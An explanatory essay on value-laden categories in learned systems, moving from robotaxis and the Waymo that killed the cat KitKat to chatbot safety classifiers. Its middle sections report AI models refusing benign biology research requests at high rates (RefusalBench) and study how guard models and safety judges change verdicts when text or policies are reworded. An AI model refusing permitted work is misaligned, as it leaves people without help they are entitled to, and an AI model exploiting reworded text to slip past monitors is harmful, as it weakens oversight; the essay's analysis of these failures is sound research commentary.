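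A child in an inflatable dinosaur costume is also indisputably a person, but may be hard to recognise from the outside, since an inflatable dinosaur that has blown off a lawn could look nearly the same. If the software puts the chance of a child inside at 5 per cent, that estimate may be accurate. Treating the dinosaur as a child anyway is a decision about which mistake is worse. At 20 mph on Halloween, slowing down for every dinosaur delays the car by only a few seconds.

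A drifting plastic bag looks like the best counterexample to the argument that perception categories are value-laden. "Plastic bag" is an ordinary descriptive category, and the bag has no interests to protect. Values enter only in setting the threshold for ignoring it. A driver who brakes hard for a bag on a motorway endangers the people behind, while one who drives through something that looked like a bag may hit an animal or a child. The argument therefore holds for the bag only in its weaker form, which is that deciding how to act on a factual category involves value judgments.

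Yudkowsky recommends avoiding complicated value-laden boundaries by using a broader, simpler category that contains everything people care about. For example, an AI system could keep all its side effects small so that it doesn't have to work out which ones are bad. The driving equivalent is to avoid hitting anything, which works well for a vehicle moving slowly through a car park but badly on a motorway, where the vehicle would brake for every bag.

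### The cat under the Waymo

In all these cases people agree on what deserves protection. They don't agree about animals.

At about 11:40 p.m. on 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo stopped on 16th Street in San Francisco to pick up passengers. Witnesses told the local news site Mission Local (2025) that KitKat, a tabby who lived in a shop there, sat in front of the car for about seven seconds before he went underneath it. According to The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), a passer-by, Meg Brigman, crouched by the car and tried to coax him out, but he retreated towards the back. When she moved away, the car drove off and a rear tyre hit him. He died soon afterwards.

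Waymo first said that a cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". "Darted" was inaccurate, because the shop's security video shows that the cat had been under the car for about 25 seconds, as Mission Local (2025) reported in December. Waymo's spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company's own footage matched that sequence, and that it had left Brigman out of the statement to avoid suggesting she was to blame.

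It is unclear whether the software ever classified the cat, KitKat. The car has no sensors underneath, and Waymo points out that human drivers can't see under their cars either. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that a driver would probably have seen the cat go under and remembered it, whereas automated vehicles "don't have a memory". That is too strong as a general statement, because trackers routinely keep track of objects through short gaps in detection, and Cruise's software inferred the position of a hidden part of a bus. But a system that drops a hidden object after half a second would have stopped tracking the cat long before the car moved.

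How long a vehicle keeps tracking an object it can no longer see is therefore a design choice, and it may depend on the object's class. If a toddler crawled under the vehicle, most people would want it to keep tracking the child for as long as the child might still be there. If it stops tracking a cat sooner, someone has either decided that cats matter less or never considered them. Cummings also asked, in Mission Local, whether Waymo had adequately trained its software on "cats, dogs, small kids". The answer matters even to people who don't care about cats, because a gap in how the software handles small things near the wheels could also affect children.

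Brigman's behaviour was another clue. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automated driving, told The New York Times that Waymo's vehicles predict people's movements well but probably couldn't infer that a woman crouching to look under the car might signal a problem. The car could have labelled her correctly as a pedestrian and waited until she was out of the way, but no class on a list like "pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle" would have conveyed why she was there.

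It is hard to say whether a human driver would have done better. Brigman thinks a driver would have stopped to ask what was wrong, which is plausible if the driver had noticed her. Many readers who commented on Mission Local's articles thought a taxi driver would also have pulled away.

### Whose harm counts

An idealised calculation shows how much the answer matters. On the invented scale used for the braking threshold, hitting a person counts as a loss of 1,000 units, and we can assume that a cat's death counts as 5. Hard braking with a car close behind carries an expected loss of 11 units, so the vehicle shouldn't brake hard even for a cat it is certain about. On an empty street the loss from hard braking is 1 unit, so the vehicle should brake if the chance of hitting a cat is above 20 per cent. For a parked vehicle, the loss from waiting a little longer is only about 0.2 units, so it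 should wait if the chance that a cat is underneath is above 4 per cent.

Someone who values a cat at only half a unit would still have the parked vehicle wait if the chance that a cat was underneath were above 40 per cent. For anyone who had watched KitKat walk under the car, that chance was close to 100 per cent. Almost any value above zero would have justified waiting if the car had kept that information or had a sensor underneath, so a deep disagreement about the moral status of cats doesn't explain his death. Whether to fit that sensor is a harder question, since it costs money on every vehicle, but it would also protect people who end up under a car, as did the woman whom a Cruise car dragged in 2023.

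The disagreement matters much more at high speed. David Margines of Waymo has said that for large animals the company gives priority to reducing the potential for injury to humans, and that braking or swerving for small animals such as chipmunks and birds can itself be dangerous. That policy is defensible on a fast road, but it leaves open what the vehicle should do for a cat or a small dog, which somebody may love even though it is too light to endanger the passengers.

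There is little public evidence of what Waymo's vehicles do. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxi Stops for Kids Chasing Dogs Chasing Ball into Street* (2025) describes a video, which Waymo chose to post, of a car braking for a small dog that runs out from between parked cars with children behind it. *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'* (Guzman, 2023) reports a death in San Francisco that May, and another Waymo killed a dog in the city about a month after KitKat. Newswav's *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco* cites federal data showing at least 14 collisions with animals since mid-2021, five of them fatal, and an estimate that cars hit 5.4 million cats a year. Neither figure is given per mile, so they can't show whether Waymo is better or worse than human drivers, and companies can only report the collisions they notice.

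Official definitions of harm also differ. ISO 26262 counts only injury to people as harm, so a developer who follows it need not treat a hazard that kills only cats as a safety matter. OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, describes KitKat's death as direct harm by an AI system.

Some people think harm to an animal matters only because people care about the animal. Yudkowsky's sample programmers take this approach when they teach their system that cats are "sometimes valuable to people" but aren't people. On this view, developers owe some protection to KitKat, whom a whole street knew, but none to a stray. Sensors, however, can't detect whether anyone loves a cat, so a developer who wanted to protect pets would have to protect strays as well. Others think an animal's suffering counts whether or not it has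 an owner. The No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog* calls for a law requiring automated vehicles to brake for cats and other small animals. It quotes a 2022 study which found that the technology could greatly reduce animal deaths, but only if designers choose to use it that way.

The campaigners are right that someone has to choose, but an absolute duty to brake would sometimes put people at risk to protect a squirrel. A rule that applied only when braking or waiting endangers nobody would be easier to defend. KQED reported that one San Francisco supervisor responded to the death more broadly, by calling for legislation to let voters decide whether robotaxis can operate locally. Voters could hardly set a braking threshold, but a regulator could require companies to publish which animals their vehicles brake for and how much risk to people they accept when they brake.

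## What carries over to other learned systems

A robotaxi's classifier learns "pedestrian" from labelled examples, and engineers attach behaviour to that label. The car then responds to an object according to the label it receives, even if the object is near the edge of the concept or unlike anything in the examples. Other learned systems follow the same pattern. An email filter learns "spam" and hides messages it gives that label, and a chatbot learns "harmful request" and declines to answer requests it classifies that way.

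Chatbots built on large language models offer the best evidence on how far the lessons from driving apply elsewhere. Their developers train them not to help people cause harm. "Harmful" is a far more value-laden category than "pedestrian", because people can dispute ordinary cases as well as strange ones.

### From sorting requests to judging answers

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a 2025 announcement, gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a Fourth of July show, doing a school project or building explosives. No classifier can tell these cases apart if the wording is the same, so a system that sorts requests into two kinds has to treat them alike.

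OpenAI had trained its earlier models this way, to answer safe requests in full and refuse unsafe ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), the company's paper on the change, shows how badly this can work near the boundary. The researchers asked o3, one of those models, the same technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material in two wordings. It answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

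Their alternative, safe completion, judges the answer instead of the request. Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests something else. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards each answer by

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is how helpful the answer is and $s$ is how well it keeps to a written safety policy, both from 0 to 1. An answer can count as helpful if it does what the user asked or if it offers a useful alternative. With invented scores, three answers to the fireworks question might compare like this.

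| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| General principles and a pointer to licensed professionals | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Giving the middle answer is like slowing gently when a vehicle is unsure what an object is. It inconveniences a harmless user only slightly and limits the damage a harmful one can do.

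This example still has a boundary, because the full details earn the most reward once their safety score passes 0.67, even though any score below 1 means at least a mild violation of the policy. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as staying strictly within the policy, but multiplying the two scores lets extra helpfulness offset a small violation. A designer could prevent this by giving no reward below some safety score, which would bring back a hard threshold.

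OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The test is now whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", rather than whether the user is seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Obvious intent still counts, so the model should refuse even a general question from a user who announces a plan to blow up a building.

### What OpenAI's experiments found

In the cleanest test, Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They gave both versions about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use and had another model grade the answers. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, whose intent was unclear, and about as safe as the other version on benign and malicious prompts, though it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity.

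GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. This comparison is weaker evidence of the method's effect, because GPT-5 was also newer and more capable in other ways.

GPT-5's remaining unsafe answers were milder than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. Similarly, a vehicle that brakes too late to avoid a crash can still reduce the harm by hitting at a lower speed.

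On malicious prompts, the safe-completion version gained more than one point on a four-point helpfulness scale. Part of that gain comes from how the scale is defined. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal that adds safety information scores 2, so a model trained to explain its refusals will score higher even if it gives users nothing they asked for.

Human reviewers' ratings are better evidence because the reviewers judged by their own standards, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's more helpful in 30 per cent. This is strong evidence that the safe-completion version is more helpful and weaker evidence that it is safer, though OpenAI ran all these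 tests on its own method.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move towards judging outputs, but its own method keeps the model's existing boundary between requests it refuses and requests it answers. The method changes only what the model writes when it refuses.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, or turning down a legitimate request, is a chatbot's equivalent of a false alarm. *RefusalBench* (2026) measured it with benign, borderline and dual-use prompts about biological research. Across all models and prompts, 30.2 per cent of responses were refusals. On identical prompts, the rate ranged from 0.6 per cent for three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, to 94.9 per cent for Kimi K2.6.

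A low refusal rate isn't necessarily good, because some prompts were dual-use, and a cautious developer might want the model to refuse those. The results on the benign prompts are more informative because those prompts were written as legitimate research requests. Three models still refused more than half of them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 per cent of the benign prompts but only 51.9 per cent of the borderline ones. This reversal came from four subfields that involve designing things, which suggests that the model was reacting more to the topic than to the risk. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 with safe completions, as it did GPT-5, the method has not eliminated over-refusal in biology. Some of this caution may be deliberate, since a missed hazard in biology could be far worse than a delayed experiment. That would justify a low threshold for refusing, but it would not justify refusing benign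 prompts more often than borderline ones.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

In language, the closest counterpart to class flickering is a verdict that changes when a text is reworded but keeps its meaning. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested this on six guard models, separate models that check a chatbot's answers for harmful content. One guard gave the polite refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but scored another polite refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", at 0.41 and labelled it unsafe. Presumably the word "unsafe" lowered the second score.

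They then had a language model paraphrase a large set of answers. At least one paraphrase changed the label for fewer than 1 per cent of the answers a guard had confidently rated safe, but for between 36 and 75 per cent of those it had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the guard.

The second range looks alarming but is probably inflated. An answer counts as flipped if any one of its paraphrases changes the label, so the rate grows with the number of paraphrases. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of changing it, ten paraphrases give

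$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

or 40 per cent. Several of the reported rates are also round numbers such as 50 and 75, which suggests that few answers fell into the confidently unsafe group.

Training can make the verdicts steadier. Pinneri and Louizos trained each guard to give every paraphrase in a set the same target score. Using the average score as the target reduced flips, but partly by pushing everything towards "safe", and accuracy fell. Stability alone was a poor goal, as it is for class labels on the road. A second method set a lower target, near the main group's scores, when a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest. It reduced variation between paraphrases by about 58 per cent and raised accuracy by about 2.5 per cent on average.

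The improvement didn't fully extend to new styles such as legal jargon and pirate talk. After training, flips among confidently safe answers rose for two of the larger guards, from 6 to 10 per cent for LLaMA Guard and from 19 to 27 per cent for Granite Guardian.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) changed the wording of the rules instead. They tested judges, language models that read a written safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then label the behaviour safe or unsafe. They reworded the policy, and three human annotators confirmed that its meaning had not changed. They also reran each judge on identical input to measure its random variation. In a separate test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

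| Judge | Verdicts that differ on identical input | Extra changes when the policy is reworded | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The most disruptive rewording moved the policy's exceptions to the front, which changed 9.1 per cent of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond its random variation. Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. Their figures don't really support that, since for every judge, changing the policy from strict to lenient moved at least four times as many verdicts as rewording it did. Nearly all of those verdicts moved in the expected direction, from unsafe to safe.

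GPT-5.6-sol, the only large, top-tier model of the five, showed no extra changes from rewording. Its verdicts still varied from run to run, and 31 per cent of its changes occurred in clear cases under an equivalent policy. In one of the paper's examples, an agent correctly refuses an illegal request, but a judge calls the refusal unsafe every time until an irrelevant exception moves to the front of the policy. The stable verdict appears to be wrong, so steadiness and correctness need separate tests.

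More recent evidence shows an even smaller effect. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 guards that approve or block an AI agent's next action. The study reworded the user's English request but left the action unchanged. No general-purpose model changed more than 1.4 per cent of its verdicts beyond what a change in spacing caused, and the most capable models' verdicts barely changed.

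The two results are compatible because those guards could rely on the unchanged action, whereas Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text being judged. One of the steadiest guards, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdict with and without the user's request in all 3,660 comparisons. It was perfectly consistent because its verdicts didn't depend on the request. Judging the action alone works when the action is plainly dangerous, but not when only the request shows whether the user wanted it.

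### When people disagree about the label

Rewording experiments assume that one verdict is right, but people don't always agree on one, as the disputed slides in the dioxin study showed.

Researchers can measure such disagreement in one form of content moderation, judging an AI agent's behaviour. ASSEBench, one of the collections Weng and colleagues used, has 1,476 records, each with one human label by a strict standard and one by a lenient standard. The two labels differ for about 10 per cent of the records. Both can be correct by their own standard, so these differences aren't careless mistakes.

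To interpret an accuracy figure, readers need to know which labels it was measured against. A classifier that matches the strict labels 95 per cent of the time could match the lenient ones anywhere between 85 and 95 per cent of the time.

The human labels also provide a comparison for how often the judges' labels changed when the policy went from strict to lenient. Weng and colleagues chose their main sample so that half the records were ambiguous. If the records in the policy test had the same balance, the human labels would change for about half of them. DeepSeek's labels changed for 70.5 per cent, Claude Haiku's for 32 per cent and Gemini Flash's for 35 per cent. The comparison is rough because the judges' policies may not exactly match the annotators' two standards, but it suggests that models differ considerably in how much they respond to the words "strict" and "lenient".

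Developers may also define "harmful" differently. Before retraining, the six guard models that Pinneri and Louizos tested matched the human labels on a common set of answers between 48 and 81 per cent of the time. Weak models could explain part of that gap, and different definitions of harm could explain another part. Road datasets have the same problem with kick scooters. Some teams label the rider as a pedestrian and others as a wheeled rider, although they agree that a person is there.

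### Smiles, tanks and burritos

In the 2000s, writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, debated a more general version of this problem. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then giving them the goal of producing it. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) objects that a very powerful machine might satisfy the learned concept by filling the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard had already replied that such a machine would easily tell a real smile from a tiny picture of one.

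Yudkowsky argues that telling two things apart is different from knowing which one people want. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take $2^{65536}$ forms, so there are $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways to divide all possible images into smiles and everything else. An enormous number of these divisions fit any realistic training set. How a system generalises determines which one it learns, and this may differ from the correct one, which depends on what people value.

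He illustrates this with a possibly untrue story about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. The network classified every test photograph correctly, but it had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the tanks had been photographed under clouds and all the empty forests in sunshine.

The essay also describes a danger that a robotaxi largely avoids. A robotaxi encounters whatever happens to be on the road, but a system told to produce as many smiles as possible searches for whatever scores highest under its concept of a smile. It therefore tends to find things that the concept wrongly counts as smiles.

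Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* proposes a partial remedy: learn a simple concept that covers as little as possible beyond the examples. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits, but it covers infinitely many numbers. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" covers nine, and "primes from 3 to 19" covers seven. A list of the four examples is narrower still, but it would exclude every new case.

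In Arbital's main example, an AI sees five good burritos and has to make another that is safe to eat. Nobody can list every poison to avoid, but a burrito close to the five examples probably contains none. The AI would also prefer ordinary methods, such as buying the ingredients, and would flag unusual steps for a person to check. Arbital reports no experiment and doesn't present this as a full solution, since a strong enough search might find a dangerous burrito that fits even a narrow concept.

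In vehicles, the proposal works only if the designer narrows the concept of "safe to drive through", so that anything unfamiliar stays outside it. Narrowing "pedestrian" instead would exclude a woman pushing a bicycle. For a chatbot, the equivalent concept is "safe to answer", and narrowing it too far causes the over-refusal that *RefusalBench* measured.

### Extending a concept to new cases

Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of Aligned AI, works on what to do when a concept has to be applied to cases it was never defined for. In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls the breakdown "model splintering" and the repair "concept extrapolation". In one of his examples, every smiling face in the training images has the word "happy" written across it, and all the other faces have "sad". The system later encounters a smiling face marked "sad", and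 the training labels don't show whether the expression or the word mattered.

Armstrong wants the system to notice this, work out both possible meanings and, if necessary, ask a person. He says that whether this approach will work for human values in general is "far more an experimental question than it is a theoretical one".

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried the idea in a simple video game. During training, the coin that earned the reward was always at the far right of the level, so an agent could do equally well by learning "get the coin" or "go right". The team then placed the coin at random positions in 50,000 new levels.

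| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right by simple rules, without learning | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Concept extrapolation, pursuing both possible goals | 65.4% |
| Concept extrapolation, after a person picks the right goal | 71.7% |

The standard agent had mostly learned to go right. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. The new method first explored 50 of the changed levels without reward and produced two candidate goals. A person could then choose between them by comparing two pictures. Pursuing both goals is much like a vehicle planning for two possible classes at once.

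The gain is modest, and even the best agent missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. Unlike the standard agent, it had practised on the changed levels, which may account for part of its lead. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper tests it in a single game with two obvious candidates. "Flourishing", one of the concepts Armstrong hopes to extend, could have thousands. The method also relies heavily on one human answer, as Waymo's software did at the school bus in Austin.

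Armstrong and colleagues cite the Tempe crash as a case of a system learning the wrong goal from too few examples. That explanation fits the classifier's failure, but engineers had written the prediction rules by hand, so no method for extending learned concepts would have repaired them.

### Where the comparison with driving fails

A vehicle that can't identify an object can still measure the space the object occupies and rely on that. A chatbot's answer has no comparable property. The nearest equivalent is how much practical detail it contains, which is roughly what safe completions restrict. But a bread recipe is also full of practical detail, so someone still has to judge which details are dangerous.

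Many disputes about driving also end once there is a collision. After the Tempe crash, people argued about who was to blame, but not about whether the car should have hit Elaine Herzberg. A language model's dangerous answer may lead to harm months later or never, and people may not connect the harm to it. Developers therefore have to grade answers by expected harm. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, a language model did most of that grading. The human ratings matter so much because, if the grader's criteria for harm resemble those used in training, both can miss the same harms.

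Categories that depend on rules, such as closed lanes and loading school buses, also lack these advantages, so failures involving them are probably more like a chatbot's problems than the Tempe crash is. A chatbot can recognise a risky request and still give too much weight to being helpful, much as Waymo's software ranked another rule above waiting for the bus.

Unlike the car, the chatbot doesn't have to respond within a tenth of a second, so it can work through a policy first or ask what the user needs. It can also answer only part of a request, while a car can't safely stop halfway into a junction. But some users hide what they want from the chatbot, whereas pedestrians don't try to make the car misclassify them.

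### Broad judgement instead of lists

Critics of "Magical Categories" argue that later developments have made it outdated. Neural networks trained on chess records now play well, though Yudkowsky mocked the idea of training a chess program on winning and losing games. His count of possible concepts shows that a learner needs some built-in preference among them, but it doesn't show that real networks have a bad one. If someone asks a modern language model whether microscopic smiley faces are what people mean by happiness, the reply will be that they aren't. On this view, a system that has learned from a vast range of human writing will capture a concept like "harm" better than any list of forbidden topics could.

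The studies of judges and guards partly support this. The large general models handled rewording best, and when researchers deliberately changed the policy, the judges' verdicts almost always shifted in the right direction. Safe completions rely on the same ability, since no list could specify in advance how much detail is acceptable in every answer.

Defenders of the essay reply that its argument did not concern whether a clever machine could give the right answer. A model trained to please human raters would reject the smiley faces whatever governed its behaviour elsewhere. The same doubt applies to the descriptions that driving models write. For familiar borderline cases, though, the critics seem to have the stronger argument. The question remains open for cases far from the training data, about which one video game provides little evidence.

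OpenAI hasn't abandoned lists either. In training, it assigns each safety-related prompt to a category, such as privacy or illegal activity, and each category has a written policy. People can still read the policies, object to a line and change it, which is one advantage a list has over unaided judgement.
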